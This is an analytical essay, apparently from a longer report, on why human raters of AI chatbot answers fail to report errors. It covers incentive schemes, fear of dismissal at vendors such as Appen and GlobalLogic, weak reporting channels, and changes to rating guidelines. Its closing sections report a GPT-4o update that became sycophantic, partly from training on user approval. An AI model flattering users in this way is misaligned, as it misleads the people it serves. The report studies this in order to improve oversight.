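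A vendor could test for diffusion of responsibility by sending some answers with seeded errors to one rater and others to five, and telling the raters how many people will see each answer. If raters in the groups of five each report fewer errors than those working alone, they are probably leaving reports to others. The vendor would have to keep ratings private and not score raters on agreement, or conformity could produce the same result.

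### Paying for informative disagreement

Economists have designed payment schemes that use colleagues' reports without simply rewarding the majority answer. In peer prediction, a rater's pay depends on how her reports relate to those of others, and is designed to make honesty pay best even though nobody checks the truth. *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme in which matching on a rare answer earns more than matching on a common one.

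The peer truth serum is a simple scheme of this type, which Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe. Suppose raters on a project flag 10% of answers and pass 90%. The scheme then works like this:

1. Choose a random colleague who rated the same answer as Carla.
2. If their ratings differ, pay her nothing.
3. If they match, pay her 1 divided by how common that rating is. Two flags earn 1/0.1, or 10 points, and two passes earn 1/0.9, or about 1.1 points.

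Carla thinks there is a 30% chance that a colleague will flag the warfarin answer. For an ordinary answer that looks fine to her, she puts the chance at 4%. Her expected points are:

| Answer | Simple agreement: flag | Simple agreement: pass | Peer truth serum: flag | Peer truth serum: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 0.30 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.07 |

Under the peer truth serum, the rater does better by flagging the warfarin answer and passing the ordinary one, even though she expects most of her colleagues to pass both. She does better to flag an answer whenever the chance that a colleague will flag it is higher than the overall rate of flags.

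The scheme's main weakness is that it protects only a minority that is larger than usual, not a lone expert. If only 5% of raters know about the interaction, a flag is worth 0.5 points and silence is worth 1.06.

The guarantee of honesty also requires that raters know the overall rate of flags and expect their colleagues to be honest. A rater who sees an error must think a colleague is more likely to flag than a rater who sees none does. Raters must also care about their average score. Zhang and colleagues point out that many employers prefer to pay a bonus for scores above a cut-off, in which case honesty may no longer be the best strategy. A rater who flags everything gets the 10-point reward more often than an honest rater, because she gets it whenever her colleague flags.

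Raters might also flag too much. Frongillo and colleagues studied a related scheme, by Dasgupta and Ghosh, which subtracts matches expected by chance. This stops raters from drifting towards all giving the same answer. But in the example where raters' shared and personal impressions vary equally, they drift towards flagging half of all answers, whatever threshold the developer wanted. Frongillo and colleagues suggest letting people choose between low, medium and high, and having the developer decide which of these count as a flag.

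*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) instead rewards judgments that are more common than raters predicted. Each rater reports whether the model's answer is wrong and predicts what share of the others will say it is. Suppose 30% of raters flag the warfarin answer, but the average prediction was 15%. Each flag scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and each pass scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Raters also earn points for accurate predictions.

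People who notice an error should expect more flags than those who don't. The average prediction includes both groups, so it tends to be lower than the true share of flags. This depends on everyone starting with the same expectations and on colleagues being honest. The original version also needs many raters, though later ones work with as few as two. Raters on a five-minute task also don't have time for the second question.

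*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, proves that the method doesn't need to assume shared expectations if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. Such a pool may be easier to arrange with models than in a check that uses three raters.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging than the theory. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. According to Lehmann, participants quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and people on a fixed wage were more truthful. The game made coordination unusually easy, and honesty took no effort, so results might differ in real rating work. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 peer-prediction schemes and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet justify using them. Many are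 too complicated for participants to understand, so the incentives can't work as intended.

Simply telling people that honest answers earn the most has worked better. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec that Lehmann describes, paying people a little for each name they claimed to recognise led them to claim they recognised more invented names. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers told them that honesty would earn them the most. But the statement can be false, since honesty may not earn the most if other people lie, and raters who found out might stop trusting the vendor.

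A vendor can make the statement much closer to the truth by checking some answers. Lehmann notes that comparing reports with the truth is better whenever possible, and that checking a random sample is enough to preserve the incentive. A pharmacist could review one in 20 medical answers, and the vendor could pay 20 times the usual bonus to raters who had judged that answer correctly. Carla would then gain by flagging the error even if every colleague passed it. Raters who dislike risk might prefer smaller, more frequent bonuses.

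### Separate ratings and a named reporter

A simpler remedy for conformity is to have people rate separately before any discussion. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), participants identified breeds in pictures they could see only briefly. The researchers took three to six people's separate answers and kept a label if at least two thirds agreed on it. These labels were more accurate than the average participant's. Some of the gain may have come from discarding pictures people disagreed about, which are often the hard ones.

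GlobalLogic's raters apparently submitted separate ratings before their meetings, so starting independently wasn't enough. The vendor also has to keep those first ratings, as with judgements recorded before an AI's verdict, and let raters continue to disagree. Denton and colleagues recommend that developers consider publishing each annotator's response alongside the combined label.

The obvious remedy for diffusion of responsibility is to make one person responsible. Diekmann (1993) points out that the volunteer's dilemma also has equilibria in which exactly one player acts, but that groups usually can't reach them without coordination. A vendor can coordinate raters by naming one to report problems with each answer. Myatt and Wallace show in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* that a group left to itself may settle on someone for whom volunteering is relatively burdensome,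 so the vendor should choose the rater carefully.

The named rater also has to be able to notice the error. If she has a 30% chance of noticing it and everyone else leaves reporting to her, the error goes unreported 70% of the time, far more often than with five unassigned raters. A nurse would be a sensible choice for medical answers, and her colleagues should still be able to flag errors themselves.

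Making errors easier to report would help whether or not anyone is in charge. In the example with five raters who all know about the error, reducing the burden of reporting from 20% of the benefit to 2% lowers the chance that nobody reports it from 13% to less than 1%.

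## Fear of losing the work

Suppose the vendor makes Carla responsible for reporting problems with medical answers, pays her for the time it takes and lets her write as little as she likes. She may still approve the warfarin answer if she thinks people who report problems lose their jobs.

### Motives for silence

Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, sort workplace silence by motive. Defensive silence comes from fear of the consequences of speaking up. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, when people think speaking up won't change anything. Prosocial silence comes from a wish to protect colleagues or the organisation.

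Carla's silence is defensive if she worries about her contract, acquiescent if she thinks nobody reads the flags, and prosocial if she is protecting Ana, who has already passed the same answer and might lose her account for it. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers misread the motives for silence more easily than the motives for speech. A vendor that guesses wrong will probably choose the wrong remedy. For example, a promise not to punish anyone does little for a rater who thinks nobody reads the flags.

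Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed contract raters who withheld their names for fear of losing their jobs. One described a "culture of fear" that harmed the quality of the work. The raters said they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task and didn't know where their feedback went, which gives even raters who aren't afraid a good reason to stop commenting.

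The same article describes an incident that could encourage prosocial silence, in which workers withhold concerns to protect their colleagues. Accenture, another Google vendor, briefly had its writers review obscene prompts for Bard. After one of them complained to the personnel department, the project abruptly ended for the whole US team, while some writers in Manila kept working on Bard. The worker who complained may have wanted this outcome, but a colleague who needed the hours could conclude that one person's complaint can end the project for the whole team.

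### What employees hold back

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They had kept quiet about pay, colleagues' and managers' performance, and problems with how the organisation worked. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued, and they mentioned outright punishment less often.

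People may hold such fears without any bad experience in their current job. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used interviews and surveys to identify beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. They include the beliefs that you need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem, that you shouldn't go over your boss's head, and that speaking up harms your career. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the study controlled for personality and working conditions.

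Such beliefs are hard to correct because people who stay silent never test them. If Ben never flags an answer he is unsure about, he never learns whether his vendor would mind. The belief about solid data fits him especially well because he has only a suspicion.

These studies mostly concern regular employees with a manager they know. Temporary workers have more to fear, because a company can get rid of them by not offering the next job. *How Precarious Employment Affects Health and Safety at Work* (Underhill and Quinlan, 2011) found that fear of losing placements discouraged agency workers in Australia from raising safety concerns. A rater who notices a bad medical answer has even less to gain by reporting it, because the answer endangers a stranger, whereas the agency workers were in danger themselves.

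### Nurses who reported more errors

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) is the best-known evidence that a team's climate affects how many errors come to light. Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital teams and found higher detected error rates in the better-led teams, although she had expected those teams to make fewer errors. The highest team's rate was about ten times the lowest team's.

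One explanation was that nurses in the better-led teams were more willing to talk about mistakes. To check this, a second researcher observed the teams and interviewed their members without knowing the teams' error rates or survey results. The researcher's ranking of the teams by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. In the least open teams, nurses feared blame and kept mistakes to themselves.

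Eight teams is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each team had made. Nurses in the better-led teams may have noticed more errors, since people who discuss mistakes learn what to look for. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a low count of reported errors as good news. If raters on one project flag 20 answers per thousand and raters on another flag five, the second project may have a better model, or its raters may be more afraid to report errors.

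### Suspension without a reason

Raters have reason to worry about their income. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% of workers had experienced a suspension, and 88% of those had received no pay for it. (The accompanying text calls 31% "nearly a quarter", so one of the two is wrong.) The typical worker had been with their current employer for only a year.

Many workers didn't know what could get them suspended. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear.

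One former Outlier worker logged in and found a notice of suspension for violating "community guidelines". The support team replied with what looked like a template. The worker wrote to a favourite manager to say goodbye, and the manager got the account restored after the worker had spent three months without work. The worker concluded that an automated system had suspended the account for no good reason.

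Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's task platform Mechanical Turk, said that workers never learn why they were suspended. Platforms say they withhold the details to avoid helping scammers. The concern is fair, since cheats who know what gave them away can change it. But withholding the details also leaves honest workers guessing which actions could get them suspended.

Even a small perceived risk of suspension can make flagging errors expensive for a rater. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 hours a week, a two-week unpaid suspension costs her $870. If she believes that each flag adds a one-in-1,000 chance of such a suspension, she expects to lose 87 cents per flag, compared with the $1.25 she earns for a five-minute task. For a three-month suspension like the Outlier worker's, the expected loss is about $5.65 per flag.

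The effect of this risk also depends on which flags she thinks can lead to suspension. If she thinks only wrong flags do, the risk mostly deters people like Ben. If she thinks any flag might, the risk discourages flagging in the same way extra effort does, and can stop even Carla from reporting.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Many raters also have to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal certain information about their work. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), NDAs discouraged thousands of contract workers from speaking out about their conditions. The union added that they were discouraged even from talking to Google staff outside their own team.

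An NDA that covers a project's details would normally stop Carla from posting the warfarin answer online. It doesn't obviously stop her from flagging the answer, because a flag goes to the people who gave her the task. But it could still make her more cautious in general, particularly if she isn't sure what it covers. Some whistleblowing laws limit what employers can forbid, but they can't reassure a rater who doesn't know about them.

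NDAs also make it harder to find out how often raters stay silent. A rater who approved a dangerous answer out of fear would have to describe confidential work to tell a researcher about it. The most frightened workers may therefore be missing from surveys, which would make fear look rarer than it is. The AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey may also be biased in the other direction, because it probably attracted people with grievances.

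### The Appen dismissals

Ed Stackhouse had rated Google's search results and then Bard's answers for about ten years through the vendor Appen. In a letter dated 15 May 2023, Stackhouse warned Congress that haste could make Bard dangerous. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) includes the letter among the submissions to a hearing held the next day.

On 31 May, Appen notified Stackhouse and five other raters that it had dismissed them, citing "business conditions". The workers found this hard to believe because, as Alba reports, Appen had just sent them several emails offering bonuses for longer hours. According to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), they had also received an unsigned NDA minutes before the notice.

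On 14 June, the union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles such disputes. It named both Google and Appen as employers, and alleged that they had fired the six for organising and barred them from discussing the dismissals in public. Google told Bloomberg that the dispute was between Appen and its workers, and that it respected the workers' right to join a union. Appen didn't answer Bloomberg's questions.

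On 23 June, nine days after the charges, Appen told the workers that they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

The timing and the offers of overtime make retaliation plausible, but the case ended without a ruling on it. Appen may have reinstated the six workers because it expected to lose, or because their back pay, at about $14 an hour, would cost less than a lawsuit.

Six people lost their jobs, apparently because of a public warning, but were reinstated within a month. Michelle Curtis, one of the six, believed she wouldn't have been reinstated if she had acted alone. A rater without a union might therefore give more weight to the dismissals than to the reinstatement.

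Ed Stackhouse continued to speak out, travelling to Washington in September 2023 to urge lawmakers to listen to AI workers. Stackhouse said in the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023) that "the threat of termination is always there".

In January 2024 Google ended all its contracts with Appen, effective 19 March. At least 2,000 workers in the US and Canada stood to be affected, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024). Business Standard reported that Google said it wanted its vendor operations to be as efficient as possible, and that Appen said it had not known about the decision beforehand. No evidence links the decision to the letter, which was by then eight months old. But Google had accounted for about a third of Appen's revenue, so Appen had its own reason to avoid upsetting Google.

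### The GlobalLogic dispute

The dispute at GlobalLogic began on 21 January 2025, when Ricardo Levario and other union members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 of their colleagues a survey about pay and working conditions. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. A manager told staff that they could still chat about films and pets, but that money and days off weren't appropriate subjects to share with everyone.

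Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company. The head of personnel replied the following Monday morning, and by 1 pm Levario had lost his job. He said the company told him he had violated a new policy (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*).

GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, a super rater who had complained about layoffs. He had recorded his disciplinary meeting and shared the audio in a private union chat, where a team leader found it. The company also fired a third worker, who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

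The union's first complaint, filed on 18 February, alleged that GlobalLogic had illegally restricted talk about pay and that Levario's dismissal had put a "chill" on his colleagues. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. It also told Eidelson that it audits its suppliers and expects them to treat workers fairly.

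More than 200 contractors then lost their jobs that summer. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports that they alleged the layoffs were part of a broader effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Andrew Lauzon, one of those dismissed, told WIRED that the company's stated reason was that the project was winding down. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* also links the layoffs to the union drive in its headline, but the order of events alone doesn't prove the link.

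The layoffs are weaker evidence of retaliation than the three earlier dismissals. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds in the first months of 2025, and Fraizer put the number of raters at about 1,400 by May. Laying off 200 people would be a clumsy way to punish a few organisers, though a company could hide targeted dismissals within a larger layoff. Each of the three workers dismissed earlier had done something specific that management disliked, and Levario lost his job within hours of a reply to his complaint.

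In the latest available records, the labour board (NLRB) still listed the February complaint as open in December 2025 (*GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers*, 2025). It still listed a second complaint, about a dismissal and dated 30 May 2025, as open in April 2026.

That same month, the board ruled on a different group of Google contractors, who were writers and design analysts at Accenture. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) reports that the board considered Google their joint employer and found that the company had illegally refused to bargain with their union. Google can contest this in court. The ruling doesn't decide anything for GlobalLogic's raters, but it weakens Google's standard answer that a vendor's workers are the vendor's responsibility.

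### Whether the same fear stops a flag

These cases alone do not show that raters are too frightened to report errors. For that to be true, raters must fear losing their work, believe that reporting an error makes this more likely, and withhold errors for that reason.

There is good evidence that workers fear losing the work. It comes from different vendors and years, and includes unpaid suspensions as well as workers' feelings. Rachael Sawyer, the GlobalLogic rater, told Fraizer that people learned they had been laid off when their logins stopped working on a Monday morning.

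There is much less evidence that raters think flagging an error puts their jobs at risk. As far as the published accounts show, nobody in either dispute lost a job for flagging an answer. Those who did lose jobs had written to Congress, surveyed colleagues about pay, complained to a parent company or shared a recording. Vendors dislike that kind of attention, but error flags are part of what they sell. Stackhouse's letter comes closest to an error report because it warned about the product, but it was public and concerned the pace of work, not a particular wrong answer.

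Even the most striking quotation in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity study doesn't show that fear of losing work keeps raters from reporting model errors. A worker with post-traumatic stress disorder described having to "stay silent and not complain" or risk dismissal, but this was about distressing content, not model errors. Another worker recalled a model's false claim that the herb ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, but the study doesn't mention whether they reported it.

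Raters can lose work because of how they handle a task. Stackhouse said that an automated system locked raters out for days or weeks if they took too long. Raters could release a task that had too little time, but too many releases could also lead to a lockout. Google disputed that AI automatically flagged workers for exceeding time targets. If Stackhouse was right, raters have reason to fear losing work even if they don't believe the vendor dislikes flags. A rater who stops to explain an error risks a lockout for slowness, and one who releases the task to avoid a bad rating risks a lockout for releasing too many.

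The rating guidelines could also make a correct objection look like a mistake. Google's instructions in 2023 included an answer about Michael Jackson that dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed the error as minor in context, so a rater who marked the answer down heavily for the wrong date might lose accuracy points. Without clear standards, she might then ignore more serious errors too.

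At GlobalLogic, the conflict may have more directly affected how workers handled their doubts. Fraizer reports that the company expected content moderators to be 97% accurate but forbade them to ask each other too many questions. Under such a rule, Ben can't easily ask a nurse whether the warning he remembers covers ibuprofen, so he has to flag the answer on a suspicion or leave it unflagged.

Fear can also make people report more. A rater who passes an error on a gold task may lose her place on the project, so if she suspects that any answer could be a test, flagging is sometimes the safer choice. Suppose she thinks a flag adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of suspension and passing a wrong answer adds a 2-in-1,000 chance. If she is sure the answer is wrong, flagging it is safer. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that it's wrong, passing it adds a risk of just 0.6 in 1,000, so keeping quiet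 is safer. At these odds, a rater who fears losing the work would flag an answer only if she thought it was more likely wrong than right.

Dismissals don't always intimidate people into silence, either. Union membership at GlobalLogic tripled after Levario lost his job. The increase shows that a frightened workforce can become more outspoken, although joining a union isn't the same as reporting a model's errors, and people often join because they are afraid.

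Fear of losing the work probably suppresses public warnings. It may well also discourage raters from messaging supervisors about recurring problems, because those messages expose the sender and can look like complaints. The case that fear suppresses ordinary flags is much weaker, except where flagging slows raters down or the standards are unclear.

### How to find out

A vendor that already seeds errors could check whether raters flagged them at a different rate after a dispute. Suppose raters flagged 60% of seeded errors before their vendor dismissed organisers and 50% afterwards, while the rate at a similar vendor without a dispute fell from 60% to 58%. The dismissals might then account for about eight points of the ten-point fall.

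The comparison should follow the same people, since otherwise the rate could fall because the most outspoken raters had left. It should also count flags separately from messages to supervisors. If only the messages become rarer, the fear of complaining hasn't reduced flagging. Because layoffs often leave the remaining staff with more work, the vendor would also need to compare raters with similar deadlines and ask some of them privately which errors they had noticed.

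An experiment could separate fear from workload more clearly. The vendor could choose half the raters at random and have an outside organisation remove their names from their flags before managers saw them, while all raters kept the same deadlines and pay. If the anonymous raters flagged more seeded errors, fear of being identified would be a likely reason. They might also flag more correct answers, since nobody could hold a false alarm against them. The vendor would have to keep its promise of anonymity, and the raters would have to believe it.

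Researchers without access to a vendor could use a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how many people have done something without revealing which ones. Half the raters get four harmless statements, such as "I have rated answers at night", and say only how many are true of them. The other half get the same four plus "I have passed an answer I knew was wrong because I feared losing work". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of raters have done it.

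The method needs far more people than the 160 in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. If answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, a sample of 160 gives a margin of error of roughly 31 percentage points, so a result of 20% could occur even if nobody had done it. With 2,000 raters, the margin falls to about nine points.

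## Where a report can go and who acts on it

Suppose Carla has time to report the warfarin answer and isn't afraid of losing her job. She still needs somewhere to send the report, and someone at the other end who can act on it. This can fail in four ways:

1. No channel exists. Her screen has one button for each response and nothing else, and she doesn't know whom to write to.
2. The channel can't carry the report. She can give the answer one star out of five, but one star might also mean that it was dull.
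3. The instructions say the answer isn't an error. For example, they tell her to judge medical answers only on tone.
4. The report arrives but changes nothing.

A missing or inadequate channel prevents the report. Carla can still report errors when instructions are restrictive or her reports are ignored, but she learns that doing so is useless. This lowers b, the benefit of a correct report, in the formula for the reporting threshold. Suppose reporting takes effort worth 0.2, a wrong report carries no penalty, and getting an error fixed is worth 1 to her. If every correct report leads to a fix, she reports any answer she thinks is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If she learns that only one in ten does, b falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 2, so she stops reporting even errors she is certain of.

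A developer who then gives her a better comment box may get nothing from it, because she gave up on comment boxes months ago.

### Who may question the client

Some of the best evidence about these channels comes from people who label data for other kinds of AI. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia.

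Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, said that when she couldn't answer an annotator's question, she asked the team leader. The team leader could pass it to a quality analyst, who could pass it to a contact at the client, which had the final say.

Each person on this route can settle a question, and it then goes no further. If Elisabeth, the leader and the analyst each settle half of the questions they get, only one in eight reaches the client. Settling a question early is sensible when it is a single question with an obvious answer. But if 40 annotators ask about the same instruction and their leaders answer them all, the client never learns that the instruction is confusing.

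Elisabeth also remembered a project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She concluded that she had been wrong all along. Deferring to the client is reasonable for many labels. Whether an SUV counts as a car, for example, depends on what the client wants to do with the data. But a rater who has learned to defer on such questions may also defer on factual ones that don't depend on the client, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin.

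In Sofia, a client wanted every face in a collection of photographs labelled by sex, age group and one of seven ethnicities. The list had no obvious place for an Indonesian, for example. Yet Ali, the annotator who managed the project, couldn't recall anyone asking him about it. To the client, the lack of questions would have looked like a sign that the instructions were clear.

Miceli and colleagues found that annotators mostly thought the labels were self-evident and assumed that clients knew best. An annotator who sincerely found the labels obvious had no doubt to report, so she doesn't count as silent here. But Anna, an intern at the company, suggested other reasons for the lack of questions. Most of the workers were refugees from the Middle East, and it was hard to discuss the finer points of race and gender without a shared language. She also suspected that clients would prefer a vendor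 that "doesn't ask too many questions". The researchers may have missed some doubts too, because some annotators in Sofia gave them simplified answers in limited English.

### What reaches the client

Vendors are much better at passing corrections to workers than at passing on workers' objections. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. Their companies typically had one quality checker for every four or five annotators, and a senior checker and a project manager then checked the work again before the data left the company.

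The client's mistakes were harder to report. Some labelling tools let annotators raise a problem, but the discussion took place in separate messaging apps, often with screenshots, so anyone who later opened the dataset would see the label but not the discussion about it. Only problems that annotators, checkers and team leads couldn't settle among themselves reached the client.

One annotator had to label grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original guidelines hadn't asked for. The annotator objected that the distinction sometimes made no difference, for instance when a fence stood in front of the grass and the car would keep its distance from the fence anyway. He was told he was just being lazy.

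That suspicion has some basis, because his suggestion would have saved him work, and people do give false answers to save work. But acting on most complaints about pointless instructions would make the complainer's job easier, so a vendor that discounts them all for that reason will never learn of a bad instruction from the people who follow it. It would be better to ask an engineer whether the car needs to tell grass from gravel behind a fence.

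Only one of the 25 annotators described a suggestion that the client had adopted. He had proposed a magnifying-glass icon to make small images easier to enlarge. The client may have been more willing to adopt this suggestion because it didn't cast doubt on any of the client's labels.

Wang and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who used labelled data to build AI systems. The interviewees had no direct channel to the annotators and knew little about who the annotators were or how they had been trained. Only two of the 12 thought contact was unnecessary. One company told its annotators how their work had improved its model, which is an easy way to show people that what they send is used.

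*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how task forms and scores can keep doubts from reaching even a team leader. The study includes 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres in India in 2022. Every answer there had to be right or wrong, with no way to record uncertainty. If a checker changed an answer, the original annotator got an error on their record.

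An annotator called Teju had to decide whether two products in online shops were the same, but she couldn't tell whether one of them was a film or a video game. Her colleagues read the descriptions and weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, told her to skip the task, because managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped. The data recorded only a skip, even though several people had noticed that the product description was ambiguous.

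Team leaders also sent the client a report at the end of each day with the number of tasks received, finished and pending, the number of annotators, and their hours. When a labelling tool stopped working for three hours, the report included a line about it below the table. The report had no similar place for what annotators had learned about the data, so the client could not find out from it about the product that nobody could identify.

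The centres rated each annotator from 1 to 4, partly on "goodwill", which included how compliant the annotator had been. Someone who kept disputing the client's instructions might reasonably worry about getting a worse rating.

Workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk have no team leader to filter their questions, but reporting a problem can still be hard. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who post tasks for such workers. They argue that a worker who wants to flag a problem has to reach someone who can make decisions, often through the platform, and has much less power than that person.

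These studies mostly concern images and products, and many chatbot raters at least have a comment box. To find out whether comments get through, a developer could ask a few trusted raters to report 100 real errors in the usual way, then look for those reports at each stage. If 90 reach the vendor's checkers, 20 reach the developer and two lead to a change, most of the reports are lost between the vendor and the developer, and a better form for raters would do little about that.

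### Google's rule on skipping

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters were supposed to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. New guidelines that month required them to rate the parts of a specialised answer they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. They could still skip a task if a large part of it was missing, or if it contained harmful content that they needed to sign a consent form to rate. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a TechCrunch report on the change.

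One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task "to someone better".

Google replied that raters also judge style, format and other qualities. It added that ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, a defence it later repeated to Bansal. A spokesperson told Engadget that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters would judge only what they understood. The company also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new test of factual accuracy.

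Google has a point about style, since a rater doesn't need to know any pharmacology to see that an answer is badly organised. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) accepts this but says the change looks like a lowering of standards to process more data. The note could even be an improvement on a bare skip, which gives no reason, because it at least records that nobody competent has checked the facts.

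The new rule works only if someone uses the notes. Suppose three raters who know nothing about warfarin each give the dangerous answer 6 out of 7 for clarity and add the required note that they lack expertise. If the software averages the scores and drops the notes, the developer sees only a 6. If it sends any answer with three such notes to a pharmacist, the new rule is better than the old one. Google didn't explain in its public statement what happens to the notes.

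The note doesn't suit Ben very well either. He half remembers a warning about painkillers and blood thinners, but a rule to rate only what he understands gives him a good excuse to leave it out, and writing it down takes extra time. The instructions could ask raters to mention any suspicion, however weak, and promise not to count it against them.

FACTS Grounding might not catch the error either, because it checks whether answers are accurate with respect to material supplied with the question, and people asking about a headache don't usually supply a medical reference.

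### When the definition of an error changes

Bansal's Guardian investigation describes another change to the guidelines for Google's raters. Starting in 2025, raters no longer had to count it as a safety violation when the model repeated hate speech or sexually explicit material that the user had typed first. Google replied that its policies on generating hate speech hadn't changed.

Both accounts can be true, because the rule on generating hate speech can stay the same while the rule on repeating it becomes looser. There are good reasons to allow some repetition. For example, a user translating a threatening message for the police needs the insults included.

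The change still makes it harder to compare flag rates over time. Suppose raters used to flag 40 answers in every thousand for hateful language, and 25 of those only repeated the user's words. Under the new rule, which excludes such repetition, they flag the other 15. Anyone who compares the two figures could conclude that the model has become much safer, when only the definition has changed. A developer can avoid this mistake by recording which version of the guidelines each rater used and having raters judge some old answers again under the new rules.

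When guidelines allow a model to repeat a slur, a rater who thinks a particular repetition is harmful has to break the rules to flag it. A separate box for answers that follow the guidelines but still seem wrong would let her report it. Without that box, the developer will have trouble finding out if its guidelines are mistaken, because everyone who follows them will produce data that agrees with them.

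### What OpenAI's testers reported about GPT-4o

Testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and their concern reached the people in charge, who launched it anyway. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed explanation of that decision.

Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing of this update. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style.

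The good test scores meant less than they seemed to, because none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had to weigh its results against a few subjective impressions, and it based its decision on the positive response from users in the trial. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

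The right response to a report is easier to see in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that models often seem odd during development, that a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release, and that relying on people's impressions feels risky.

The good results should have reassured OpenAI only to the extent that the tests could detect the problem. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw in its behaviour, and testers say that something feels off about 70% of the flawed updates and 30% of the good ones. An update that testers say feels off then has about a 21% chance of being flawed. If every good update passes the standard tests and only a fifth of flawed ones do, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%, and launching looks sensible. If the tests don't measure the flaw, flawed updates pass as often as good ones, and the chance stays at 21%.

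The user trial may have been misleading. OpenAI acknowledges that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so a model could do well in a trial because it flatters people. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new training signal, which the company believes helped to weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users' preference for agreeable answers could therefore have helped make the model sycophantic and then improved its results in the trial.

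The testers who said that something felt off had already spoken up, so more courage or better job security wouldn't have changed much. They needed a process that could turn a vague worry into a specific one. For example, OpenAI could have asked each of them for three conversations that had felt wrong and looked for what those conversations had in common. This might have taken a few days, about as long as OpenAI took to launch the update and start withdrawing it.

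A tester may still have suspected sycophancy in particular and not mentioned it. The account comes from the company that made the decision, and it doesn't cover what individual testers may have held back.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination (making things up), deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good and the only evidence was people's judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, explain the known limitations of each update, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly.

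The most important of these is the permission to block a launch on qualitative evidence, because a new test for sycophancy only helps with sycophancy. That permission will also delay some good updates. With the numbers above, 27 good updates and seven flawed ones in every hundred would feel off to someone. Those odds make a short investigation reasonable, but probably not an automatic veto.

### Reports from outside the company

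OpenAI had realised by the Sunday after the launch that something was wrong, partly from users' feedback. But flattery is easy to spot, and millions of people were seeing it. Someone outside the company who finds a subtler flaw may not know where to report it.

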